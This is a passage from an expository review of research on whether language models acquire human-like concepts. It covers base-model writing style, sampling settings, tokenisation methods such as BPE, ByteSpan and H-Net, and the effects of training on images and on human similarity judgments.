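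A human author's style also changes during a text, so the researchers compared each model's error with the difference between the two halves of the human texts. The base version of Llama 3.1 405B came closest to people overall, with an error about as large as that difference. Most models failed on the dimension that contrasts explicit references with ones that depend on the situation, such as "here" or "yesterday", and they tended to be too explicit. Davinci-002, an older base model from OpenAI, did especially well on this dimension. Milička and colleagues note that the advantage of base models agrees with the findings of Alex Reinhart and colleagues (2025), who also had models continue human texts.

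These scores are averages, so errors in opposite directions can cancel out. A model that made news too narrative and fiction not narrative enough could have an average error of zero. The result is also limited to English. The researchers found no base model that worked properly in Czech, and those they tried repeated themselves or switched to English.

Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues (2026), in *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?*, argue that continuing a passage is an easy test because the model can copy the passage's style. Instead, they described a situation and asked seven post-trained models to write a suitable text. Every model's text differed from human text in each of five registers, and larger models were not consistently closer. The study left out base models because they tend not to follow instructions, so it is an open question how closely their text would match human text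 when they have less to copy.

Base models differ from people more clearly in variety. In *More Aligned, Less Diverse?*, Gude, Santos-Ríos and colleagues (2026) analysed opening paragraphs of New York Times articles, along with versions that models wrote from the headline and first three words. The base models were LLaMA, Falcon and Mistral models from 2023. The researchers used a hand-built grammar of English to identify the constructions in each sentence and the grammatical type of each word, such as a verb that needs two objects. They measured the variety of constructions and of word types by their entropy, using the same formula as H(p) above.

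The journalists used a greater variety of constructions than any model, but the base models used a greater variety of word types than the journalists. Post-trained models from 2024 and 2025 used less variety of both than the older base models. They also tended to avoid names, dates and measurements, and added phrases like "killing all on board" to the ends of sentences. Because these models are newer as well as post-trained, the study can't show that post-training caused the differences.

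Gude and colleagues also describe an earlier analysis of the base models' texts, which found that individual journalists differed more from one another than from any model. The analysis concluded that a model writes like an average journalist, but we would expect the same result if a base model is a mixture of speakers. A mixture of many authors is naturally closer to each of them than they are to one another, even if each text in it reads like the work of one person.

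### How the sampling method changes the text

A base model computes probabilities, and a separate program uses them to choose each token. The program can sample from the probabilities as they are, but most people who use language models adjust them first. The commonest adjustment is temperature, T, which changes each probability to

q′ = q^(1/T) / Σ q^(1/T)

A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. At 0.5, the matching model's .7, .2 and .1 become .91, .07 and .02, almost the same as the sharpened model's probabilities. At 0, the program always chooses the most likely token, so a perfect model of human text would never write the other two words, which people choose a combined 30 per cent of the time.

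Another setting, top-p sampling, keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to p, and discards the rest. This removes many tokens that no person would write, but also some that people do. Gude and colleagues list a temperature of 0.7 and a top-p of 0.92 for all their models. In the three-word example, that temperature gives probabilities of .81, .14 and .05. The first two add up to .95, which exceeds .92, so the program would never choose the third word, which people use one time in ten. These settings may therefore account for some of the missing variety in the models' grammar, but they can't explain why the older base models had more variety than people in their word types.

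Milička and colleagues generated most of their texts at temperatures of both 0 and 1 and found no systematic effect on style. The most relevant exception is GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is not a true base model because OpenAI had post-trained it. When continuing a text, it was among the more human-like models at a temperature of 1 but the second least human-like at 0. In Czech, some models at a temperature of 0 repeated one sentence or paragraph indefinitely. Such repetition can result from always choosing the most likely token, so it is poor evidence of what the model has learned.

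Anand and colleagues sampled from both kinds of model at a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 0.95, so sampling settings are unlikely to explain the difference they found between the two.

### Text by earlier models in the training data

Cross-entropy training makes a model resemble its corpus, and recent corpora include text generated by other models. Developers add synthetic text on purpose, and web pages collected since late 2022 contain chatbot output. Milička and colleagues regard davinci-002 as the last OpenAI base model trained without such text. They say that newer base models, including Llama, may have learned from the output of other models, but they did not measure this.

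If a tenth of the corpus came from the sharpened model in the example and the rest from people, the ideal model would give the three words probabilities of about .72, .19 and .09, which are hardly different from the human probabilities. But chatbot text is spread unevenly through a corpus. It is probably common in chat transcripts and generic advice, and rare in old novels. A recent base model might therefore write much like a person when it continues a novel and much like an assistant when the context resembles a chat with one.

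Recent base models may have been trained on text written by AI assistants, which affects how far researchers can generalise from them. If one of these models writes about grief without mentioning feelings, it may have learned the habit from assistants' text. Comparing it with a model trained only on text from before 2022 would help to show whether it did. In the English tests by Milička and colleagues, the Llama base model still came closer to human style than davinci-002 did, so any synthetic text in its corpus did little harm there.

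### From human-like text to human-like concepts

A model can have human-like concepts and still write unlike people. Lowering the temperature changes the text a great deal but not how the network represents a given passage, because the adjustment comes after the last layer. Post-training changes the network, but much of its effect on writing may be stylistic. Anand and colleagues subtracted a base model's average vector from that of its post-trained version, then removed the resulting direction while the post-trained model wrote. In 7 of 11 models, the share of texts that Pangram flagged as AI-written fell by 73 to 98 percentage points. Most of the texts they inspected kept their topic. A difference that can be removed along a single direction is unlikely to reflect a change in the model's concepts, such as how it groups birds.

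A close match to human text also doesn't show that a model's concepts match human ones, because measures of text average over ordinary passages. Suppose that one token in 10,000 depends on whether a penguin counts as a bird, and that a model with a different concept of a bird has 3 extra bits of loss on each of those tokens. Its average loss would rise by 0.0003 bits per token, which is far too small a change to detect in any of these studies.

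A perfect match in every possible context would be much stronger evidence that a model has human concepts. The model would answer questions about penguins and continue stories about unfamiliar animals as people do, and no written test could distinguish it from them. People who regard concepts as abilities would probably say that it had ours, at least as far as they can be expressed in writing, but anyone who regards concepts as mental representations could still ask how the model produced its answers.

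Many failures in base-model text have little to do with concepts, and simple changes to the test can identify them. If a model repeats itself only at a low temperature, the sampling causes the repetition. If its reply overlooks a traveller's preference for outdoor seating but is suitable after a reminder, the model had lost track of the goal rather than misunderstood it. A model may also write too knowledgeably when writing as a ten-year-old, a mistake that many adult novelists make.

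A failure caused by a difference in concepts would persist despite these changes and follow the boundaries of a category. For instance, researchers could introduce invented animals in various stories, call them birds, and say that they swim and can't fly. If the model gave them scales and gills in most of the stories, not just one, but gave feathers to invented birds that fly, it would be treating flight as more important to being a bird than people do.

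Unusual cases can also provide the best evidence that a model matches human concepts. For example, if a dog were altered to look like a raccoon, most people would still expect its young to be puppies. Researchers could have a base model continue new stories of this kind, with animals and alterations it is unlikely to have read about. Stock phrases would be little help, so human-like continuations would suggest that the model had learned something like the theory behind the human category. If changing the model's representation of "dog" then changed what it wrote about the young, that would show the text depended on that representation.

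Kang and colleagues mention one failure that might be conceptual. They say that when language models answer personality questionnaires as simulated people, the scores for each trait match human norms well, but the correlations between traits are too strong. A model with an oversimplified idea of personality, in which traits go together more neatly than in real people, would produce this pattern. Kang and colleagues suggest instead that combinations of traits are too rare in the training text for a model to learn them accurately. They present no data on the point and don't say whether it applies to base models in particular.

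None of these studies counted how often base models mention feelings, people or physical detail when writing about particular things, though these are the kinds of property on which assistants' lists differ most from people's. MAUVE is a poor substitute for such a count because, as Kang and colleagues themselves warn, the kind of embedding it relies on typically ignores a speaker's emotional state. A direct test would collect human passages about grief, have a base model continue their openings at a temperature of 1, and count these kinds of property in the human and model continuations.

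## Whether dividing text into different units would help

A base model reads text as tokens, and a program called a tokeniser fixes the set of possible tokens before training begins. If tokens don't match the units that carry meaning for people, the model may have to build its concepts from the wrong units, and better ones might bring its concepts closer to ours.

Calling new units "better" can mean three things. The units might more closely match words or morphemes, the smallest meaningful parts of words (such as "robin" and "-s" in "robins"). They might help a model predict text and do well on tests. Or they might give it more human concepts. Evidence for one of these is not evidence for the others, since a model could be trained on text divided perfectly into morphemes and still represent the penguin as the most typical bird.

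### How byte-pair encoding chooses its units

Most base models use byte-pair encoding (BPE) or a similar method. BPE starts from single characters, or from the bytes that encode them. It counts how often each pair of neighbouring units occurs in a sample of text, merges the most common pair into a new unit, and repeats this until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size.

Suppose the sample contains "robin" five times, "robins" three times and "robotic" twice. Suppose also that when two pairs are equally common, the one further left is merged.

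| Merge | Count | robin | robins | robotic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r + o | 10 | ro·b·i·n | ro·b·i·n·s | ro·b·o·t·i·c |
| ro + b | 10 | rob·i·n | rob·i·n·s | rob·o·t·i·c |
| rob + i | 8 | robi·n | robi·n·s | rob·o·t·i·c |
| robi + n | 8 | robin | robin·s | rob·o·t·i·c |
| robin + s | 3 | robin | robins | rob·o·t·i·c |

After two merges, all three words share the unit "rob", although robins and robots are unrelated. After four, the units for "robins" happen to be its morphemes, "robin" and "s". The fifth merge joins them, so the plural becomes a single unit with no visible link to the singular. When merging stops depends on the vocabulary size, not on meaning. Common words usually end up whole, while rare ones stay in pieces.

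Most tokenisers first divide the text at spaces and punctuation, and BPE does not merge across those divisions. A fixed phrase such as "kick the bucket" therefore never becomes one unit, even though its meaning does not come from its separate words.

### Whether models can make up for poor units

Zimmerman, Hudon and colleagues (2024), in *Tokens, the oft-overlooked appetizer*, argue that this matters because a model learns which tokens occur together and also builds meanings out of them. In their view, BPE produces poor building blocks and obscures some of the patterns of co-occurrence. For instance, if "robin" is sometimes a single token and sometimes split into pieces, the evidence about robins is spread over several units. They accept that BPE is efficient, because it fits as much text as possible into a given amount of training.

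A network can avoid some of these problems because each layer recomputes a token's vector using the tokens before it. When a model reads "rob" and then "otic", its vector for "otic" can come to represent the whole word. A base model can't use later tokens when it computes the vector for "rob", so it would have to assemble a word's meaning at the word's last token or later.

Shani and colleagues compared several ways of extracting a word's vector, including using only its last token and averaging all its tokens. Averaging gave the most consistent results, which may mean that the last token does not reliably represent the whole word. However, three of the eight models were encoders, which process each token using the text after it as well as before it, and the most consistent method is not necessarily the most accurate.

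Better, though indirect, evidence suggests that models can work with very different units. In *No Single Tokenizer Feature Reliably Predicts Downstream Language Model Performance*, Lopardo, Salim and colleagues (2026) tested TokSuite, a set of 14 base models with the same design and training text but different tokenisers. The vocabularies range from 259 units, little more than one for each possible byte, to about 250,000. On average across five languages, the overall scores of the best and worst models differed by only 4.5 percentage points. On one benchmark, however, scores ranged from 36 to 82 per cent. Small models also do little better than chance on some tests, which makes their overall scores look more alike.

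Tokens make spelling hard for a model to recover, so even strong models can miscount the letters in "strawberry". A child knows what a strawberry is long before learning to spell the word, so this failure reveals little about a model's concept of a strawberry. Among the TokSuite models, scores on spelling tasks were mostly poor predictors of scores on other tasks.

Shani and colleagues found that neither the number of tokens nor the pattern of tokenisation correlated with how well their models matched human categories, but they give no coefficients. The items on their list averaged 1.65 tokens each in BERT and Gemma, and between 2.19 and 2.35 in the other families. They list only eight families of tokeniser, and with eight data points a correlation must reach about 0.7 to be statistically significant, so the check could easily have missed a moderate effect. BERT shares less than 16 per cent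 of its vocabulary with any other group and has some of the best category scores, so the comparison can't separate the effect of its tokeniser from that of its design. A more sensitive test would use a single model and compare items that are single tokens with similar items that are split into several.

### Cutting text where it becomes hard to predict

Letters within a word tend to be easier to predict than the start of the next word. After "robi", the next letter is almost certainly "n", but many things could follow "robin". Infants seem to use similar patterns to find words in speech. *ByteSpan* (Goriely, Salhan and colleagues, 2025) points out that some recent language models divide text in much the same way.

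One of these is the Byte Latent Transformer, which Pagnoni and colleagues introduced in 2024. As Goriely and colleagues describe it, a small model reads the text byte by byte and computes the entropy of its predictions, which measures how uncertain those predictions are. One version keeps bytes together as long as the entropy is below a fixed threshold, and another does so as long as the entropy keeps falling. A larger network then processes each group, or "patch", as one unit, and the small model fills in the individual bytes.

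ByteSpan uses these rules to create a fixed vocabulary that an ordinary model can use. In one example using surprisal instead of entropy, the threshold rule divided "unstable" into "u", "n", "s" and "table", while the falling rule divided it into "un", "stabl" and "e". Only the falling rule separated the prefix, and neither rule kept "stable" whole.

The table compares four English tokenisers with vocabularies of 32,000 units. The morpheme score reflects both the share of real morpheme boundaries that a tokeniser finds and the share of its own boundaries that are real. A perfect score is 1.

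| Tokeniser | Match with morphemes | Match with lexical decisions | Tokens per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| BPE | 0.648 | 0.344 | 1.13 |
| BPE vocabulary, longest match first | 0.821 | 0.337 | 1.11 |
| ByteSpan, threshold rule | 0.890 | 0.192 | 1.46 |
| ByteSpan for half the vocabulary, BPE for the rest | 0.860 | 0.318 | 1.12 |

Much of the improvement in the match with morphemes comes from how the tokeniser divides words, not from its use of predictability. The tokeniser in the second row learns its vocabulary by BPE, but divides a word by repeatedly taking the longest unit that fits instead of replaying the merges. This change accounts for 0.173 of the 0.242 difference between BPE and the threshold version of ByteSpan. The threshold version also cuts words into more pieces, which gives it more chances to cut at a real boundary. The fairest comparison is between the second and fourth rows,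 where the number of tokens per word is almost the same and the match rises from 0.821 to 0.860.

In a lexical decision task, people see a string of letters and decide as quickly as they can whether it is a word. The score in the table, from work by Beinborn and Pinter, averages four correlations between the number of tokens in a string and people's speed and accuracy, for words and for non-words. The tokeniser that matched morphemes most closely scored worst.

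However, the lexical decision score depends only on how many pieces a word is divided into. Dividing "robins" into "robin" and "s" gives the same score as dividing it into "ro" and "bins". People recognise common words quickly, and BPE tends to leave those words whole, so its token counts may predict people's responses mainly because they reflect word frequency. The score is therefore no better than reading times as a test of shared concepts, and whether units match morphemes depends only on the tokeniser. Goriely and colleagues did not train language models on the new units, so their study measured where the boundaries fall but not how well models perform with them.

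### Letting the model learn its own units

Hwang, Wang and Gu (2025), in *Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling*, had a model learn where to divide text while it learned to predict it. Their design, H-Net, reads bytes. A small encoder turns each byte into a vector x that also reflects the bytes before it, and the model then compares neighbouring vectors:

p_t = ½ [1 − cos(W_q x_t, W_k x_{t−1})]

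Here t is the position of the byte, W_q and W_k are matrices the model learns, and cos is the cosine similarity. A new chunk starts wherever p is at least 0.5, which means the cosine is zero or negative. A cosine of 0.8 gives a p of 0.1 and no boundary, while a cosine of −0.6 gives a p of 0.8 and a boundary. Only the vectors at boundaries go on to the main network, which has most of the parameters. A decoder then spreads the results back over the bytes and predicts the next byte.

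All-or-nothing boundaries are hard to train because a slight change in p usually doesn't change where they fall. H-Net therefore blends the result for each chunk with the results for earlier ones. A chunk keeps its own result if p is 1, but if p is 0.6, 40 per cent of the blend comes from earlier chunks. This makes the predictions change smoothly with p, so training can adjust p.

Without further guidance, the model might make nearly every byte a chunk, or make too few chunks to predict well. A second term in the loss encourages one boundary for every N bytes:

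N/(N − 1) × [(N − 1)FG + (1 − F)(1 − G)]

F is the share of bytes that start a chunk, and G is the average p. With N set to 6, the term equals 1 when F and G are both one sixth, 1.8 when both are one half, and 6 when both are 1. The term's weight is only 0.03, so the model can miss the target if that improves its predictions. With a target of 6 bytes per chunk, the model settled at 4.7 or 4.8, close to the 4.6 bytes per token of GPT-2's tokeniser. The main network can also be an H-Net, which adds a second stage that groups the chunks into larger ones.

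The table shows results for the larger of two model sizes. All the models are base models trained on the same English web text with about the same amount of computation. Bits per byte is the total surprisal of the text divided by its length in bytes, and lower is better.

| Model | Where it divides text | Bits per byte | Average on seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | GPT-2 tokeniser | 0.730 | 55.5% |
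| H-Net | At spaces and similar characters | 0.726 | 57.1% |
| H-Net, one stage | Where it learns to | 0.728 | 56.2% |
| H-Net, two stages | Where it learns to | 0.715 | 58.2% |

Learned boundaries did better than spaces only when the model had a second stage. The two-stage model has 1.6 billion parameters and the Transformer has 1.3 billion, but size alone does not explain the result, because the version that divides at spaces also has 1.6 billion. The benefit was greater in Chinese, which has no spaces between words. On a Chinese test of working out what a pronoun refers to, the two-stage model scored 66.3 per cent and the token-based model 59.9 per cent.

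In the examples that Hwang and colleagues show, the one-stage model mostly divides English at spaces. The second stage of the larger model sometimes joins words, either into a fixed phrase ("such as") or just an article and a noun ("the backbone"). A network trained only for prediction and compression therefore learned units close to words, which fits the view that text passes on human distinctions. Spaces make word boundaries easy to find, so it is stronger evidence that the model often still divided the text between words after the researchers removed the spaces.

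H-Net also handled text in capitals much better than the token-based model. In a test with four possible endings for each passage, capitals reduced the token-based model's score from 58.0 to 43.0 per cent, but the two-stage H-Net's only from 62.2 to 61.7. A tokeniser usually divides "ROBIN" differently from "robin", into units that rarely appear together in the model's training text. Models evidently compensate for familiar divisions much better than for unfamiliar ones. The division affects whether a model recognises the word, but not necessarily what it has learned about robins.

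Dang, Nakagawa and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Targeted Dynamic Chunking for Tokenization-Free Hierarchical Model*, changed the target during training, keeping N at 5 for the first 60 per cent of steps and then raising it gradually towards 6.5. The average test score rose from 51.1 to 51.7 per cent at 1.3 billion parameters and from 50.4 to 50.7 at 680 million. At the smaller size, the adaptive model also produced shorter chunks, so its main network used more computation per byte. In one example, the ordinary H-Net split "checking" after "ch" and "model" into three pieces, while the adaptive version kept both words whole.

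These gains are small, and the comparison with token-based models is hard to interpret. Dang and colleagues' smaller token-based model averaged only 42.1 per cent on the seven tests, while a similarly sized one in Hwang and colleagues' study averaged 53.3 per cent.

### Whether better boundaries make better models

Earlier studies reached different conclusions about whether models perform better when their tokens match morphemes. Lopardo and colleagues cite work by Hofmann and colleagues in which dividing words at morpheme boundaries helped models interpret complex words, but they also cite several studies that found no benefit. Their own, much larger study compares 29 measures of tokenisers, including how closely tokens match morphemes, with the performance of 159 base models in nine languages.

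Nineteen of the measures correlated significantly with performance, but the strongest correlation was only 0.27, which accounts for about 7 per cent of the variation. Almost every measure was associated with better results on some tasks and worse results on others. Combining two measures hardly helped.

One of the measures is new and tests whether tokens are natural units of language:

U = lowest PMI between neighbouring characters + λ × lower of the entropies at the two edges

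As with words, PMI (pointwise mutual information) is high for characters that occur together unusually often. Entropy at a token's edge is high when many different characters can appear next to it. A token therefore scores well if its characters tend to occur together and it can appear in many contexts, as a whole word can. In English, TokSuite models whose tokens scored higher on this measure performed worse (ρ = −0.85). The correlation was −0.58 in Turkish, but there was no consistent relationship in the models that Lopardo and colleagues trained themselves.

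The TokSuite tokenisers come from different developers and differ in many ways, so this result does not show that natural units do harm. The models are also small, so the results might not hold for the largest ones. Still, given this study, it is unsafe to assume that a tokeniser with more human-like boundaries will produce a better model.

### Choosing units for surprisal

Researchers who compare base models with readers have a related problem, because readers' units may not be the model's. GPT-2 divides "don't" into "don" and "'t". The Penn Treebank, a collection of English sentences with their grammar marked, divides it into "do" and "n't". Kiegeland, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2026), in *On the Proper Treatment of Units in Surprisal Theory*, argue that researchers should first choose the unit that suits their question and then convert the model's probabilities to it. To do this, they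 add up the probabilities of every string σ of the model's symbols that corresponds to a given string u of the chosen units:

p(u) = Σ p(σ)

For example, suppose a model gives the single token "robin" a probability of 0.20 and the token sequence "rob", "in" a probability of 0.05. The letters then have a total probability of 0.25. If a fifth of those cases continue as "robins", the word "robin" has a probability of 0.20, or a surprisal of 2.3 bits.

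Simple rules for dividing text can fail. If a program identifies words by the space before them, "Hale" at the start of a text counts as a different word from "Hale" in the middle. Splitting text into clauses at commas works for "end, he said" but not for "1,000". Sometimes the characters alone do not show where to divide the text. One string of Chinese characters can mean either that an auction of ping-pong balls is over or that the ping-pong paddles have sold out, depending on where the reader divides it.

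Kiegeland and colleagues therefore treat tokenisation as an implementation detail. This weakens one argument for new tokenisers, that a model must divide text into the same units as people do to predict it as they do. Two models with different tokens could in principle give every sentence the same probability. In practice, one set of units may still make human-like predictions easier to learn.

### Predicting sentences or concepts

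Other proposals change what the model has to predict, and *From Found to Designed* (Shani, 2026) surveys many of them. Large Concept Models (Barrault et al., 2024) work with vectors for whole sentences instead of tokens. Another approach gives words or phrases with the same meaning a shared target. Suppose a model gives "mother" a probability of 0.3 and "mum" a probability of 0.2, and the text says "mother". In ordinary training, the surprisal is 1.7 bits. In a simple version of the shared target, either word would count as correct and the surprisal would be 1 bit, so training would not penalize the model for failing to guess which word the writer preferred.

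Shani warns that working above the level of tokens is not the same as working with human concepts. The Hourglass model groups tokens into longer units only to save computation. Sentences are not concepts, since even "The robin sang" combines at least two concepts.

The evidence on shared targets is the most relevant to the claim about more human concepts. Shani reports that shared targets have made models more robust and better aligned with people, citing two 2026 studies, one by Iyer and colleagues (including Shani) and one by Zhang and colleagues. But these methods can leave the division of text unchanged, so an improvement would show that rewarding meaning over wording helps, not that better units do.

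The result also depends on how words are grouped as equivalent. If the groups come from a dictionary or another human source, part of the match with people is built in. If they come from the model's own representations, training could reinforce categories that people don't share. Shani also notes that fixing concepts too early could erase useful distinctions. A model allowed to treat "mum" and "mother" as interchangeable might learn less about when people use each, and so write less like them.

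To test whether text units affect a model's concepts, researchers need models that differ only in their tokenisers, and the TokSuite models come close. For each model, they could measure how well its representations match people's typicality ratings within categories such as birds and tools. They would also need models with the same tokeniser but different random starting points, to learn how much the results vary from the starting point alone. If tokenisers matter, the models should differ most on words that one tokeniser keeps whole and another splits. If the models combine the pieces of a word as they process text, those differences should shrink in later layers.

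## Whether training on images and human judgments would help

Unlike dividing text differently, training on pictures might give a model information that the text lacks, because pictures show the colour of a robin's breast whether or not anyone mentions it. Training on people's judgments of which things are alike might also help, because the model would not have to infer those similarities from word choices. Researchers have tried both, though mostly on assistants and vision models rather than base models.

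### How developers add images to a language model

Most vision-language models start as a language model already trained on text. Developers attach a vision encoder, a network that turns each patch of a picture into a vector. A small network then converts these vectors into a form the language model can process alongside its text tokens. Developers train the combined system to predict text about the picture, such as a caption or the answer to a question, and this training often also changes the language model's weights.

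A researcher can then give the same written question, without a picture, to the language model before and after this training. Both versions have the same design and learned from the same original text, so any difference in their answers comes from the vision-language training. The difference may come from the added text rather than the images, because this training also includes a lot of text, often as questions and answers. To separate the two effects, researchers would need a third copy trained on the same captions and questions without the pictures. The studies below mostly compare published models, which come without such a copy.

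*Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It* (Qin, Varghese and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier comparisons of this kind. One model gained about 8 points on a set of language tests, but another, Molmo, did worse on MMLU than the Qwen model it was built from. More of the evidence suggests that learning from images harms performance on text than that it helps.

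### Questions about kinds of things

Qin and colleagues thought images might matter more for taxonomic knowledge, which is knowledge of what kind of thing something is. They took pictures in which every object is labeled and turned the labels into written descriptions. For a scene with a dog on a yellow surfboard, they asked models whether the scene contains a dog, then replaced "dog" with broader terms from WordNet, such as "canine", "mammal" and "animal". Each question comes with four others that name something unrelated, such as a fruit, for a total of 148,020 questions. A model gets credit only if it answers all five correctly, which random guessing would achieve about once in 32 attempts.

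The researchers tested seven pairs of models, two of which start from base models (Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2 7B). The vision-trained model did better in every pair but one. To check that these models had not memorised the answers from the original picture questions, the researchers removed the descriptions, and most of the models then did little better than chance. This check doesn't rule out that practice at answering questions about scenes helped. Practice could matter especially for the Qwen2 pair, which compares a base model with Molmo, a model that has probably learned to answer questions as well as to process images.

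The researchers then tested whether vision training had changed the knowledge itself. They asked the models questions such as "Is it true that a cat is a feline?", and in most pairs the two models did about equally well. They also compared the vectors that each model uses to predict tokens, using Park and colleagues' method for finding hierarchies. RSA gave correlations of 0.95 to 0.99 between the two models in a pair. Every model correlated with WordNet at about 0.4, and no vision-trained model came closer to WordNet than its partner. The vision-trained models' input vectors also did not place words like "cat" and "feline" closer together, relative to unrelated words, than their partners' vectors did.

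If both models encode equally well that dogs are mammals, the one that answers better must be using that information better. Qin and colleagues looked for signs of this in the Qwen2.5 pair, which had the widest gap. They measured how much closer the vector for "dog" in the description was to the vector for "mammal" in the question than to those for the unrelated terms. In most layers, a larger difference correlated with more correct answers, and the correlation was often stronger in the vision-trained model. That model's final vectors also separated questions about true categories from questions about unrelated ones more cleanly.

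The conclusion is reasonable but the evidence has gaps. Both vector comparisons use only the vectors for single tokens at the input and output, so they would miss a change in the layers between. The direct questions could reveal such a change, but they may be too easy, since most models did well on them. The analysis of how the models use their knowledge covers one pair and, as the researchers say, shows correlation rather than cause.

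They also suggest that pictures might help with categories whose members look alike. Horses look much like other equines, whereas fish and mammals share few visible features that mark them as vertebrates. The vision-trained Qwen model did better on categories whose members look more alike, with a slope of 0.52 (standard error 0.19). The text-only model's slope was 0.23 (standard error 0.17), which was not statistically significant. But the slopes differ by only 0.29, with a standard error of about 0.25 if the estimates are independent, so this is weak evidence that visual similarity affects the vision-trained model more.

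### Counting shapes from code

*A Failure of Imagination* (Singh, He and Linzen, 2026) uses a task that a picture makes easy. A short computer program draws up to eight rectangles and trapeziums, one line at a time, with the lines in random order. The model has to count each type of shape. It can recognise the shapes immediately from the drawing, but if it has only the code, it must work out which lines meet and whether the corners are right angles.

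Singh and colleagues distinguish two possible effects of training a language model on images. In weak multimodality, the model can answer questions about a picture but processes text exactly as it did before. In strong multimodality, its representations of text also become more visual, which should help with written problems about space.

The researchers compared instruction-tuned models from the Qwen2.5 and Mistral families with their vision-trained versions. The vision-trained models did far better with the drawing than with the code, where they did no better than the text-only models, even when they were given worked examples or allowed to reason before answering. LLaVA, a third family, also failed on the drawings, with 6 per cent accuracy, so they left it out of the later tests.

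They also trained probes to read the number of rectangles or trapeziums from each model's vectors for the code, and other probes to match those vectors with a vision model's vectors for the drawings. Both kinds worked much better than the same probes on an untrained network, so even the text-only models represent something about the drawing. The vision-trained models generally didn't represent more than the text-only ones.

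The researchers then tried a different kind of training. They made two copies of a vision-trained Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. One copy, the teacher, saw the drawing and stayed fixed. The other, the student, saw only the code and learned to reproduce the teacher's vectors at the position where an answer would begin. Training lowered

average over layers of ‖ĥ_student − ĥ_teacher‖²

where the hats mean that each vector has been scaled to a length of 1. Neither copy received any instruction to count, and the drawings in training had at most four shapes. The student usually did better than both original models at counting from code, including on drawings with up to eight shapes. The gains were modest when the prompt contained worked examples, and the student lost little or nothing on unrelated language tests.

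So a model can learn more about a drawing from its code than the usual training with images teaches it. But the student may not be "visualising" anything. The teacher's vectors contain information about the number of shapes, so a student that learns to predict them gets indirect practice at the task. It may just have become better at grouping lines of code. Singh and colleagues present the method as a proof of concept and tested it on one artificial task.

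### Removing a direction that separates text from pictures

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, asked whether vision-trained models depend on their visual training when they read text alone. They averaged a model's vectors for text and for images, and took the direction from one average to the other:

v = (μ_text − μ_image) / ‖μ_text − μ_image‖

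While the model worked on a written problem, they removed some or all of this direction from its vectors:

new h = h − α (h · v) v

With α = 1, the resulting vector has no component along v. For example, if h is (3, 4) and v is (1, 0), the result is (0, 4).

In Chameleon-7B, removing the direction at one layer lowered accuracy by 27.6 percentage points on a task about following directions on a grid. On a logic task with no spatial content, accuracy rose by 5.6 points. None of 101 random directions had a comparable effect. The researchers tested ten models from six families. In nine of them, removing the direction hurt performance more on spatial tasks than on symbolic ones. The tenth showed the same pattern when the researchers estimated the direction from real images in a different way.

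This is evidence that the models use the direction, not just that they contain it. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't show that the models picture a scene. The direction also isn't purely spatial. Removing it from another model, BAGEL, also lowered accuracy on a set of mathematics problems by 53.6 points, and tracking long sequences of non-spatial changes relied partly on the same direction.

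Removing Qwen2.5-VL's direction from the text-only Qwen2.5-7B lowered its scores on spatial tasks by 18.5 points more than on other tasks, so the model already depended on this direction without training on images. In the next generation of Qwen, the difference was about 34 points in the text-only model and 30 in the vision-trained one. The text-only model lost about 5 points on the other tasks too, whereas the vision-trained model lost none. Training on images seems to have made the direction more specific to spatial tasks without making it more important to them.

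Zhang and colleagues conclude that Chameleon's dependence, by contrast, is largely new, because removing Chameleon's direction from LLaMA-7B had almost no effect. This comparison is weaker because Chameleon was not built from LLaMA-7B. Its developers trained it separately, on text and images together from the start. Two networks trained separately can store the same information along unrelated directions, so removing Chameleon's direction from LLaMA would probably do little even if LLaMA had an equivalent direction of its own.

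### Why the results differ

Qwen2.5-VL did better than its text-only partner on questions about categories but not on counting shapes. Differences between the tasks can explain this, but the type of model can't, since both comparisons used the same two models. Someone who reads that a scene contains a dog needs only a familiar fact to say that it contains a mammal. Counting shapes from coordinates takes a long calculation that neither model does well, and it is unlike the questions people usually ask about photographs.

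Zhang and colleagues measured how much a model depends on a direction, not how well it performs. A vision-trained model could send spatial information along a different direction and still get the same number of problems right. Its vectors could also contain the same amount of information about shapes as before, as *A Failure of Imagination* found using probes.

The training objective may also matter. A model that answers questions about pictures has to use any picture it is given, but it never has to work out from text what a picture would look like. The student in the shape-counting experiment had to do something like this, as do models that generate images. BAGEL has one pathway for interpreting images and another for generating them. Removing the direction for generation harmed spatial tasks by 16.8 points more than other tasks, while removing the one for interpretation had no such selective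 effect. A probe could still read information from the direction for interpretation, so this is another case of a model encoding structure without using it as expected. But the Qwen models in the same study also depended on a direction of this kind, even though they had learned to interpret images and not to generate them. Zhang and colleagues say that it would take controlled training experiments to show whether generation makes the difference.

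Learning to match captions with pictures does not guarantee a richer representation of words either. Oneata and colleagues tested the text half of CLIP, which was trained this way, on object attributes. It scored 43.0, higher than GloVe but lower than Gemma 2B. Among the text models, its successes and failures most resembled those of the vision models. CLIP's text half is much smaller than Gemma, so its size, rather than its training on images, may explain the lower score.

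These results suggest that the usual training with images does more to change how a model uses what it learned from text than to add to its concepts. This fits the finding that learning from images was neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to match people's sensory ratings for sight. Such training could help a base model that represents human categories but makes little use of them, though most of the evidence comes from models that were already assistants.

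### Training on judgments of similarity

Training a model on human judgments is a more direct way to bring it closer to people. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, did this with vision models. Human judgments are expensive to collect, so they first adjusted one large vision model to imitate people's odd-one-out choices among 1,854 objects. It predicted 61.7 per cent of new choices, against a human ceiling of 66.7 per cent. They then used it to label a much larger set of images and trained other models on those labels.

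The labels record how close each decision was. Suppose the teacher compares a robin, a penguin and a hammer, and gives a probability of .8 that robin–penguin is the most similar pair, .1 that robin–hammer is, and .1 that penguin–hammer is. A student that gives .5, .3 and .2 makes the same choice, but its probabilities differ from the teacher's by a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.28 bits. Training lowers this divergence, so the student also learns how sure people tend to be. A penalty on changes to the student's weights helps to preserve what it learned earlier.

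The researchers tested the students against new choices they collected from 473 people at three levels of comparison. Broad comparisons use images from three different categories, fine comparisons use three images from the same category, and boundary comparisons use two images from one category and a third from another. The table shows how often the models agreed with the majority of people, compared with the 33 per cent expected from guessing.

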